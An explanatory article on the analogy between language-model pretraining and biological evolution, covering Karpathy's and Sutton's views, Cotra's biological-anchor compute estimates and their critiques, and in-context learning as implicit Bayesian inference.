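# Language-model pretraining as a compressed substitute for biological evolution

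## What does it mean to say that pretraining plays the part of evolution?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first pretrains it, which means training it to predict a very large body of mostly human-written text, and then trains it in more targeted ways. Some AI researchers compare pretraining with biological evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a baby does not start from nothing. A language model has no ancestors, and in this comparison pretraining gives it a similar head start.

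The comparison matters for forecasting how much computation human-level AI will need. Some forecasters use all the computation that nervous systems performed over evolutionary history as an upper estimate. If pretraining on human text substitutes for evolution using a tiny fraction of that computation, the estimate is far too high. Whether it does depends on what evolution accomplished and which part of a model's training corresponds to that, and researchers disagree about both.

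### From random weights to a deployed model

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The model is old by now, but OpenAI published its dimensions, and the basic training procedure is still in use. The network has 175 billion weights (also called parameters), the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network outputs a probability for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Before training, the weights are random, so the network spreads the probability more or less evenly across the vocabulary.

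Training compares this output with the token that actually came next. If the network gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 10.8 when *p* is one in 50,000 and about 0.7 when *p* is one half. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the penalty. GPT-3 went through this on more than 260 billion tokens, which took a few times 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit researchers use to measure training computation. No person has to mark the answers, because the text contains the right one at every position. And since the text includes sums, translations, recipes and legal arguments, a network that gets better at predicting it has to pick up something about all of these.

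After pretraining, a model can still adapt to what a user types without any change to its weights. It does this within its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which for GPT-3 was 2,048 tokens. A user writes a few solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern. This is called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test correctly when given only an instruction, 68.0% when also given one example, and 71.2% when given many. It could also unscramble words, and use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition once. Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones did. The model loses what it learned this way once the text is no longer in its context window, and the next user starts with the same weights.

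The GPT-3 described in the 2020 paper had no training beyond pretraining. Brown and colleagues expected pure prediction to run into limits, partly because it treats every token as equally important, and they listed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL) among the possible remedies. RL fine-tuning has since become a standard stage. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the procedure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The model receives a mathematics problem with a known answer and generates perhaps a hundred rollouts, or complete attempts. If three of them reach the answer, the algorithm raises the probability of every token in those three, including wrong turns,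 because only the final answer is scored. Karpathy likened this to sucking supervision through a straw. A rollout that may have run for a minute produces a single number, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token.

Pretraining comes before reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If a pretrained model has a 3% chance of success on each rollout, a hundred rollouts will include at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97^100). By contrast, a network with random weights that picks evenly among 50,000 tokens will produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts. Real tasks are usually easier, since many different answers may be acceptable and a designer can reward partial progress, but an untrained network is still so far from any success that reinforcement learning has almost nothing to work with. Karpathy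 calls this the cold-start problem, and his comparison with evolution describes how pretraining solves it.

### Two nested loops

The comparison treats evolution as two learning processes, one inside the other. Natural selection is the slow outer loop. Genomes vary, the animals that carry them leave more or fewer offspring, and the next generation inherits the variants that did better. The much faster inner loop is the lifetime of a single animal, whose brain learns from what happens to it. Most of what the animal learns dies with it, and its offspring inherit only its genes (humans, who also teach and write, are a large exception). But how well an animal learns affects how many offspring it leaves, so over many generations selection favours genomes that build good learners. A learner's prior is whatever it brings to a problem before it has seen any data, and a good prior makes the right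 solutions easier to find.

Machine-learning researchers had been building systems on this plan for years under the name of meta-learning, or learning to learn. *From Frege to chatGPT*, a 2024 review of how people and neural networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, describes meta-learning as training a system on a range of small learning problems so that it acquires biases that help with the next one. Brown and colleagues described language models in the same terms. Pretraining was their outer loop, which updates the weights. In-context learning was the inner loop, which runs in the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading, without changing the weights.

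Unusually, nobody had to assemble the small learning problems, because ordinary text is full of them. A web page may list twenty sums, or twenty misspelt words each followed by its correction, and a network that works out the rule from the first few lines will predict the remaining lines better. *From Frege to chatGPT* infers from this that next-word prediction might push a model to develop its own learning procedure.

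Brown and colleagues took their comparison from other machine-learning work, in particular RL², in which an outer round of reinforcement learning trains a network that then learns quickly through its activations. They were also cautious in their claims about the inner loop, because a model that improves after ten examples may have learned a new task on the spot or recognised one from pretraining. They thought that unscrambling words was probably closer to learning a new task, and that translation clearly had to come from pretraining. They used "meta-learning" to cover both.

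Sources also differ in how they use the labels "inner loop" and "outer loop". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of current systems, treats the phases of training as the inner loops and the developer's decisions about them, such as which weights to carry over and how to fine-tune, as the outer loop. This makes those decisions, rather than the training run, the slow process that shapes the model, and one of the rival readings of evolution does the same. Here "outer loop" always means the slower process that shapes a learner, and "inner loop" means the learner at work.

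The analogy is also awkward because it has only two biological stages, evolution and a lifetime, while a modern model goes through at least three processes that deserve to be called learning: pretraining, RL fine-tuning and in-context learning. Either more than one of these processes must correspond to the same biological stage, or some must be intermediate between evolution and lifetime learning.

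### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

Karpathy arrived at his phrase while answering Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that methods that make use of more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge built in by researchers. Many developers of language models think the essay supports their approach, since their models improve steadily as computation grows. Sutton disagreed in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel on 26 September 2025, saying that language models are also a way of building in a great deal of human knowledge and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

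Sutton's underlying complaint was that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, it has no goal because it doesn't act on anything, and without a goal no output counts as right. Patel replied that imitation gives the model a reasonable prior, which lets it get some answers right, and that reinforcement learning can build on those. Sutton disagreed that this was a prior, because a prior is an initial belief about some truth, and he thought a language model's training contains no truth for the belief to be about. He thought learning should work as it does in animals, which try things and see what happens, without being given examples of correct behaviour. Understanding a squirrel, he thought, would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

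Five days later Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, conceded a good part of this. People are involved in every stage of making a frontier model. They wrote the pretraining text, they curate the fine-tuning data and they tune the mixture of reinforcement-learning tasks. Nobody has a single clean algorithm that they could switch on and leave to learn from the world. Karpathy doubted that such an algorithm exists, and he addressed the two examples that people usually give to show that it does. The first is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go with no human games to copy, but Go is a small closed world, and Karpathy called it a harder version of tic-tac-toe. The second is animals, which he answered with the example of the zebra.

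A newborn zebra is running after its mother within a few dozen minutes. If it started with random weights, like a reinforcement learner, and had to twitch its muscles in every direction to find out which movements were rewarded, it would not learn to run in that time. So the ability must be largely in place at birth. Karpathy argues that the zebra's DNA encodes a powerful initial setting for its brain, produced by the outer loop of evolution. On this view, much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing on schedule, and most of the rest is fine-tuning of an already capable brain. An artificial network with billions of parameters needs a rich starting point too. Developers are not going to re-run evolution, but they have vast numbers of internet documents, and training a network to predict them sets its parameters well enough that later training need not start from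 zero. Karpathy concluded that "pretraining is our crappy evolution" and described it as one candidate solution to the cold-start problem.

In the Patel interview, on 17 October, Karpathy recalled meeting this problem himself in OpenAI's early years, when he worked on an agent that was to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as part of a project named Universe. The agent learned by reinforcement, starting from scratch. Random clicking and typing almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from, and Karpathy now thinks the attempt came far too early. By 2025 developers were again training agents to use computers, but these agents started from a pretrained language model and were much more competent.

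The zebra and web agent examples together make a good case that reinforcement learning in a complicated world needs a strong prior. The web agent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because much besides pretraining changed in the intervening years, including the size of the networks. The arithmetic of rare rewards still supports Karpathy's argument. The zebra example shows that evolution can supply a prior for standing and running, but it doesn't show whether a text corpus can supply the same kind of prior, or as much of one. The post also doesn't estimate what it would take to reproduce evolution's contribution.

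Karpathy was using the comparison to distinguish models from animals. Pretraining takes evolution's place before trial and error, but it works by imitating people, and he expects it to produce a different kind of mind. He calls the result a ghost, a statistical distillation of human documents with no body and no history of survival. Further training might make the ghosts more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as aeroplanes are from birds. He attached "double digit percent uncertainty" to his views. In November, he drew the contrast again in *The space of minds*, this time comparing what each process rewards. An animal that fails at any essential task dies, so selection favours general competence. A language model is under pressure to imitate text, collect rewards on particular sets of problems and please its users, and it can fail at something as simple as counting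 the letters in a word without any such penalty.

Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he concedes that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

### Rival mappings, and what they cost

Karpathy's mapping is one of at least four. When Sutton denied that anything in nature resembles pretraining, Patel pointed to children, who copy the sounds and habits of the people around them and later go to school. That would make pretraining a kind of childhood. Three weeks later, questioning Karpathy, Patel suggested that evolution had produced the brain's learning algorithm but not the knowledge itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that pretraining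 falls somewhere between evolution and human learning.

| Mapping | Holder | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining as evolution | Karpathy | Predicting human text supplies the starting point that selection supplies to an animal, and reinforcement learning builds on it. |
| Pretraining as childhood | Patel, to Sutton | People begin by copying others and then learn by trying, and pretraining is the copying phase. |
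| Pretraining as something between the two | Amodei, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | A model starts out blanker than a baby, so pretraining has to do some of evolution's work as well as some of a lifetime's. |
| Evolution as the design of the learning algorithm | Patel, to Karpathy | Evolution found the procedure by which brains learn, and a training run only carries such a procedure out. |

Each row implies that a developer needs a different amount of computation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its evolution anchor assumes that this training takes as much computation as all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history, or roughly 10^41 FLOP. That is more than 10^17 times the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. The report's lifetime anchor is far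 smaller because it starts from the computation that one person's brain performs as they grow up.

If pretraining stands in for evolution, a developer who has finished a pretraining run has only the equivalent of lifetime learning left to do. If pretraining is a childhood, its compute belongs with the lifetime anchor, and evolution's contribution has to come from somewhere else, perhaps the design of the network, or perhaps nothing supplies it yet. If evolution's main product was a learning algorithm, the relevant compute is what engineers use in experiments with architectures and training methods, which appears in no single model's training budget. On Amodei's reading, pretraining is partly evolution and partly lifetime learning, so a forecaster has to decide how to divide its compute between the two.

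The training text complicates these calculations because people wrote it, with brains that evolution had already shaped. If a pretraining run needs little computation, that may be because human evolution had already carried out a search that needed a lot.

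## How much computation do the evolution and lifetime anchors stand for?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) bases its estimates for transformative AI (TAI) on the algorithms of 2020 and on the human brain, the one general intelligence known to exist. It estimates that producing a brain took 10^41 FLOP counting from the first nervous systems (the evolution anchor), or about 10^24 FLOP counting from a person's birth (the lifetime anchor). A substitute for evolution that uses less computation could reduce the amount a developer needs by at most the ratio of these figures, a factor of 10^17, so the reliability of both figures matters.

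### Counting evolution's computation

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the time for which nervous systems have existed by the amount they computed at a typical moment. Nearly all animals have neurons, and animals split from other complex-celled life some 600 million years ago, so the period is roughly 10^16 seconds. Very small animals account for much of the second quantity. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses (the connections between neurons), and Cotra allows each worm 10^4 FLOP per second. The calculation is then:

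10^21 creatures × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Today's seven billion people would add about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as the worms' 10^25. But for almost the whole period there were far fewer people, or none, so Cotra treats the average creature as a worm. In places the report rounds the period to a billion years, which would triple the total, but a factor of three hardly matters here.

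The estimate depends much more on how much computation each neuron is assumed to need. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had earlier made a similar estimate from insects. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. The crudest models they consider need one to ten FLOP per second for each neuron. A simple model of a single neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, one with realistic electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million, and still more detailed models need up to ten thousand times that.

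At one FLOP per second per neuron, the total is 10^25 FLOP per second, the same as Cotra's. At the highest estimate per neuron, it is about 10^35. Shulman and Bostrom's range, for a computer that replays a billion years in one year, is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. That is 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP over that year, although the inputs they list give a low end about a thousand times higher. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is therefore at the bottom of what those inputs allow, and it is right only if a simulation can omit most of what happens inside a neuron.

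### Three figures for a lifetime

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP per second by 10^9 seconds, the roughly 32 years Cotra allows for a person to reach peak productivity, to get 10^24 FLOP. The brain estimate comes from Joe Carlsmith, then Cotra's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Processes inside neurons could add to this, but the brain has about a thousand synapses per neuron, so those processes would have to be very complicated to dominate the total.

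In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 draft, Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the estimates of the brain's computation in Carlsmith's survey range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The lifetime anchor is directly proportional to the brain's computation, so it is just as uncertain.

Cotra did not expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough. It is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft program, and by one estimate OpenAI has since used more than 2×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. Cotra therefore raised the figure by a factor of about a thousand, to 10^27, but calls the size of this correction somewhat arbitrary. One reason for it is that neural networks learn from much more data than people do. GPT-3's training text would take about a hundred lifetimes to read at human speed, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000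 lifetimes. Another is that human products tend to cost far more to make than their natural counterparts, by three to five orders of magnitude in a comparison that Cotra cites. A less efficient design also increases the computation needed in two ways, because a model that has to be larger than a brain also needs more training data.

The remaining reason, which bears directly on the comparison with evolution, is that babies may be born with what Cotra calls "baked-in priors", such as a rough sense of what faces look like, how languages are built and how objects behave. A developer might need computation to find a way to build these into a model, or the model might need some to catch up. Cotra assumes this would be fairly easy, so it accounts for only part of a factor of a thousand.

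The second correction rests on Cotra's argument that if a few million dollars' worth of computation could produce transformative AI, some company would have done it already. The report therefore rules out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduces the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, with the largest reductions for the lowest values. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to 10^28. Summaries tend to merge these steps. A 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI, for example, presents 10^27 as the estimate suggested by the figures for the brain, but those figures give 10^24, and the increase to 10^27 comes from Cotra's judgement about engineering.

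### Who pays for what a baby inherits

Cotra told Filan that the lifetime anchor applies if someone could write down the algorithm by which a baby's brain develops and learns. Running that algorithm would produce what an adult knows, so nobody would need to write that down too. The evolution anchor applies if a developer has to find the algorithm through a search as laborious as natural selection's. So the lifetime anchor includes no computation for the inherited prior (apart from the small allowance for catching up), while the evolution anchor includes all the computation needed to find it. If pretraining supplies a comparable prior, the computation needed to get it is whatever pretraining uses, which could lie anywhere between these extremes.

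Cotra's genome anchor occupies some of this middle ground. Natural selection searched among genomes rather than directly among brains. The human genome holds only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, while a brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses. The anchor supposes that a developer could likewise search over relatively few parameters, using a model that has one parameter per byte of the genome and does ten times as much computation per second as a brain. Feedback would arrive about as often as it did in evolution, with each data point taking between one and 32 years of the model's experience. At one data point per parameter and about five years per data point, training would take roughly 10^33 FLOP. Cotra's fuller calculation has a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

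The genome anchor requires less than one ten-millionth of the computation of the evolution anchor, mainly because gradient descent calculates how to change every parameter, whereas selection depends on useful variants turning up. The genome anchor therefore estimates how much computation evolution's search would take if it used gradient descent.

Cotra had doubts about it. Ordinary networks perform perhaps one to a hundred FLOP per parameter at each step, but this one would perform millions, and nobody knew how to design such a network or whether gradient descent would work on it. If learning ability were so compact, it should have cost a little over $2 million in 2020 to train a model that learned new video games as fast as a person, and no one had produced one. Cotra found a weaker reading more believable, in which the genome only indicates how much of a large network's training has to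 involve slow feedback.

The three neural-network anchors start from a model with the same computing speed and about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. Larger models need more data points, and Cotra extrapolates the number from existing systems. The three anchors differ in their horizon, which is how long the model acts before it receives one useful piece of feedback. The horizon can be a single token for a language model, while it was a generation for natural selection. Cotra thought a model might need equally slow feedback to learn how to learn.

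Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next could account for most of the training computation, after which a model would need little further training. This is the short-horizon case, and it is the closest the 2020 report comes to the idea that pretraining can substitute for evolution.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain over 32 years, after both corrections | 10^28 | 5% |
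| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
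| None of these | More than the evolution anchor allows | no estimate | 10% |

Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise. Equal weights would have given much the same median date but considerably different odds for the first five or ten years. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which no longer seems plausible according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review.

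### How much of the search was wasted?

Natural selection produced intelligence without specifically selecting for it, so a developer who aimed for it could presumably use less computation. Shulman and Bostrom list some of the waste. Much of natural selection acts on unrelated traits, such as those involved in the ongoing competition between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Intelligence also uses energy and slows maturation, so a smarter animal may leave fewer offspring, especially where most animals die before they can benefit from what they learn. A developer could avoid all of this by testing for intelligence and raising the difficulty gradually. Shulman and Bostrom did not know how much this would reduce the computation, but suggested that it might be by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

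Cotra adds that population sizes reflect how many animals a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would use, and that survival is a noisy test of ability. The report also argues more directly from AlphaStar, whose entire training run used less computation than all the nervous systems on Earth perform in one second. If developers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, but it was plainly more capable. The comparison somewhat overstates developers' efficiency because AlphaStar began by imitating human games, but that can hardly account for all of the difference. For similar reasons, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" in *Forecasting transformative AI*.

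Despite this, Cotra left the anchor at 10^41, partly to allow for computation that the calculation might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of early animals with hardly any neurons.

### A world for the worms

The largest omission is probably the computation needed to simulate an environment. Animals evolved in a physical world that already existed, but a developer repeating the process would have to simulate one. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems, and she generally expects an environment to take much less computation to run than the agents in it.

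Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of the computation needed to simulate the environment, which differ by more than thirty orders of magnitude. The forecaster Nuño Sempere proposed using the hardware that runs the video game Minecraft, or a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, as a yardstick. Over the whole period these would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible compared with the evolution anchor's 10^41. But one Minecraft computer shared among 10^21 worms would provide less than a billionth of a FLOP per second for each, too little to simulate much of an environment for them to compete in. At the other extreme, the blogger Meandering Moose allowed one FLOP per second for every atom in ten billion people, multiplied that by a million to cover other life and its surroundings, and reached 10^60 FLOP.

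Nobody knows how detailed the simulated environment would need to be, and the computation it requires depends heavily on whether it grows with the area of the world or with the number of creatures. Suppose a developer used as much computation for the environment as for the nervous systems. That would provide about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each square metre of the Earth's surface, or only 10^4 FLOP per second for each worm. If the environment needed 10^11 FLOP per second for each worm, about as much as a modest graphics card provides, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP.

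A model that learns from text avoids this computation, since the text already exists and takes almost no computation to supply. The objection therefore raises the estimate of the computation needed to repeat evolution, but not the estimate for pretraining.

### What if Earth was lucky?

Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of such a planet would see that intelligence had evolved there, just as they would if nearly every planet with life produced it. If Earth was that lucky, repeating its history once would almost certainly fail to produce human-level intelligence, and 10^41 FLOP would cover only a single attempt.

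How seriously to take this depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Under one principle, the self-indication assumption, your existence favours theories on which more observers exist. There would be vastly more observers if they evolved easily, so this principle nearly rules out the possibility that our evolution required extreme luck. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to learning so much about biology from so little evidence.

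The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers. All observers live where evolution succeeded, whether success is common or rare, so their existence does not help show which is true.

Under the second principle, only facts that observers were not bound to find count as evidence. One such fact is that complex learning evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. This suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a primitive nervous system does not take extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about the origin of nervous systems, which happened only once, or about the last stretch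 to human-level intelligence, for which there is no second example.

Timing provides some further evidence. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error and we hear only about the successes. In those cases, even a lock that would take a million years on average will have opened within a fraction of the hour. The hard locks open at fairly even intervals across the hour, and the time left at the end is about as long as one of those intervals.

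Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, so by this reasoning our evolution can have included only a handful of very improbable steps. If there were seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The same model implies that at most one such step occurred in the six million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees.

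According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the researcher Ege Erdil concluded that allowing for luck should raise the evolution anchor by no more than six orders of magnitude, to 10^47. The correction might be zero. If the abilities that matter appeared within the last ten million years, the model would not place a hard step among them, because it spaces such steps about 300 million years apart.

### The 2023 revision

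Ahuja and Schmidt had hoped to estimate the computation for the environment properly but made little progress, so they turned to another of Erdil's ideas, which doesn't require counting creatures. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules of energy a year. Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, so the energy supply limits how much computation of any kind can have taken place on Earth. Erdil adjusted for the inefficiency of real systems and for energy that played no part in evolution, and arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

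Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's theoretical minimum with the rate at which people turn energy into computation. They reasoned that the average joule reaching the Earth surely produces less computation than a joule in a person. They obtained a best guess of 1.8 × 10^37 FLOP and an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 from the energy consumption of the whole body, and 8.7 × 10^37 and about 6 × 10^40 from that of the brain alone. They suggested that anyone who trusts the method could lower the upper bound from Cotra's 10^41 to 2 × 10^40.

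This bound is less certain than its basis in physics suggests. A brain uses about 20 joules to perform 10^15 FLOP. At that rate, the energy the Earth receives in a billion years would power about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. An upper bound near 10^40 must therefore depend on large further reductions, presumably for energy that never passes through a nervous system, and the size of those reductions is a matter of judgement. Ahuja and Schmidt also concede that the approach probably leaves out the environment, because simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself.

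They doubt that the evolution anchor is an upper bound at all. The figure of 10^41 FLOP clearly fails as a limit on the computation needed to repeat evolution inside a computer, since a detailed environment, neurons that take more computation to simulate, or a simulated planet less lucky than Earth could each push the total well above it. It is more credible as a limit on what a developer needs, because developers have better methods than natural selection and no reason to copy its waste. Cotra put the chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough at about 90%, based mostly on what machine learning had already achieved with far less.

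## Does pretraining produce a learner, or only store knowledge?

Karpathy's comparison makes a pretrained network the counterpart of a newborn animal, which knows little about its surroundings but is well equipped to learn about them. In the October 2025 interview, Patel objected that pretraining supplies knowledge, whereas evolution supplies something closer to an algorithm for finding it. The human genome is far too small to specify every synapse in a brain, so evolution can't pass on much knowledge. If a pretrained network has only its enormous store of facts, pretraining hasn't replaced evolution, and developers still have to get the learning algorithm from somewhere else.

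Karpathy agreed that the genome must hold learning algorithms in some drastically compressed form. But he argued that pretraining gives a network two separate things, knowledge and general procedures for continuing the patterns in internet text, including in-context learning. He suspected that the knowledge was holding back the agents of the time, which relied on it too heavily and did badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He hoped researchers would find a way to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving procedures without the memorised facts.

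*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) had earlier suggested thinking of evolution as the equivalent of pretraining on a larger data set. On this view, machine learning combines in one step what evolution and individual learning do separately in humans. Griffiths thought that meta-learning might separate the two again.

### What the training objective rewards

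Researchers can write the two nested loops of meta-learning as a single objective:

min_θ E_T [ L_T( U(θ, D_T) ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, which the outer loop sets. T is a task drawn from a range of tasks, and D_T is a few examples of it. U is the inner loop, which takes the weights and the examples and produces an adapted learner. L_T is that learner's loss, or penalty, on new cases of the same task, and E_T averages the loss over the tasks. The outer loop therefore searches for weights that perform well after some learning, even if they perform badly before it.

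In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a well-known method, the inner loop is a short run of gradient descent. The outer loop copies the network, trains the copy on one task, measures its errors on new examples, and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will learn better. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on MAML, points out that the finished network differs from an ordinary one only in its starting weights, so whatever makes it learn quickly must be encoded in them.

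Pretraining involves no copies and no list of tasks. It minimises the penalty for each token, added up along every document:

L(θ) = −Σ_t ln p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

But the penalty at position *t* depends on how well the network uses the *t* − 1 tokens before it. Those tokens are the inner learner's data, D_T, the next token is the test, and the inner loop is whatever the network computes in its activations. The total penalty over a document therefore tests the inner learner after one token of data, after two, and so on. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) similarly argues that a technique called meta-learning, which lays many small learning problems end to end in one long input, is a kind of pretraining.

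Suppose that half the lists of dates in a corpus put the day first and half put the month first. If a network knows that the first date in a list is Christmas Day, it still has to split its probability evenly between 25 and 12, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. If Christmas Day comes later in the list, after a line that reads 31/10, a network that uses that line can put nearly all its probability on 25, and the loss almost disappears. A network that treats each line separately has a loss of 0.69 every time.

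Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, write down the best possible predictor for data of this kind. Let ℓ be the hidden source of a document, such as its date format, its language or the rule behind a column of figures. With a sum in place of their integral, the formula is:

p(x_t | earlier tokens) = Σ_ℓ p(x_t | earlier tokens, ℓ) × p(ℓ | earlier tokens)

The predictor computes what each possible source would produce next, and weights each prediction by how well that source explains the text so far. As the text gets longer, the weight concentrates on the true source.

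This formula includes both the knowledge and the learning that Patel and Karpathy argue about. The weights must already contain knowledge of the possible sources and what each tends to produce. Revising the odds of each source as tokens arrive is learning. The training objective rewards the two together. A network trained repeatedly on the same few sources can do well by memorising each one, but a network trained on a steady supply of new sources needs a procedure that works on sources it has never seen. The formula describes an ideal, and gradient descent may not find weights that come close to it.

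### A line with an unknown slope

Predicting points on a line is the standard small example, because statisticians know the best way to do it. Suppose each training sequence consists of pairs (*x*, *y*) with *y* = *wx* + noise, where the noise has standard deviation 1. Each sequence has a new slope *w*, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so memorising one sequence's slope doesn't help with the next. The network receives a few pairs and then an *x* by itself, and has to predict the *y*.

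Least-squares regression estimates the slope as Σ*xy* / Σ*x*², where the sums run over the pairs seen so far. The Bayesian estimate is Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + 1). The extra 1 is the noise variance divided by the slope variance, and it pulls the estimate towards zero, where most slopes lie. Suppose the pairs are (1, 1) and (2, 2.5) and the task is to predict *y* at *x* = 3.

| Pairs seen | Bayesian prediction | Least-squares prediction | Average squared error, Bayesian | Average squared error, least squares |
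|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | undefined | 9 | undefined |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 2.5) | 3 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The errors are averaged over all possible slopes and noise, and exclude the unpredictable noise in the final *y*. Both methods improve with more data. The Bayesian one does better because it also uses the distribution of slopes, and its advantage is largest when there is least data. Training a network to minimise squared error over millions of such sequences pushes it towards reproducing the Bayesian column, although it is given neither the formula nor the slope of any line.

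Small networks do learn to do this. According to *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models, can learn linear functions in context. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes later work by Akyürek and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on linear regression can emulate both gradient descent and ridge regression, which is what statisticians call the Bayesian formula above.

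### What happens inside the network

Patel assumed that in-context learning works by some process other than gradient descent, much as a child learns by some process other than natural selection. Karpathy wasn't so sure. He recalled a paper on linear regression in which a network's weights were set by hand so that it carried out gradient descent internally.

The line example shows how that is possible. A transformer passes information between positions by attention, which compares the current position with each earlier one and takes in more from closer matches. In a simplified version, the strength of a match is the product of the two *x* values. With a current *x* of 3, the first pair has a strength of 3 × 1 = 3 and the second 3 × 2 = 6. Multiplying each *y* value by its strength and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + 6 × 2.5 = 18, and scaling this by 1/6 gives 3, the Bayesian answer. This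 calculation is equivalent to one step of gradient descent. Starting from a slope of 0, a step of size 1/6 adds (1/6) × Σ*xy* = 1 to the slope, which again predicts 3. A second step would move the slope to 1.17, and more would bring it close to the least-squares value of 1.2.

The match is this neat only because 1/6 happens to suit these two pairs. A layer with fixed weights has to use one compromise value for all sequences. *Context Collapse* reports a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best such layer performs one step of gradient descent, adjusted for how the inputs are distributed, and that several layers can perform several steps. *When Context Sticks* (2026), which surveys the competing explanations, adds that one transformer can implement several estimation methods and switch between them depending on the prompt.

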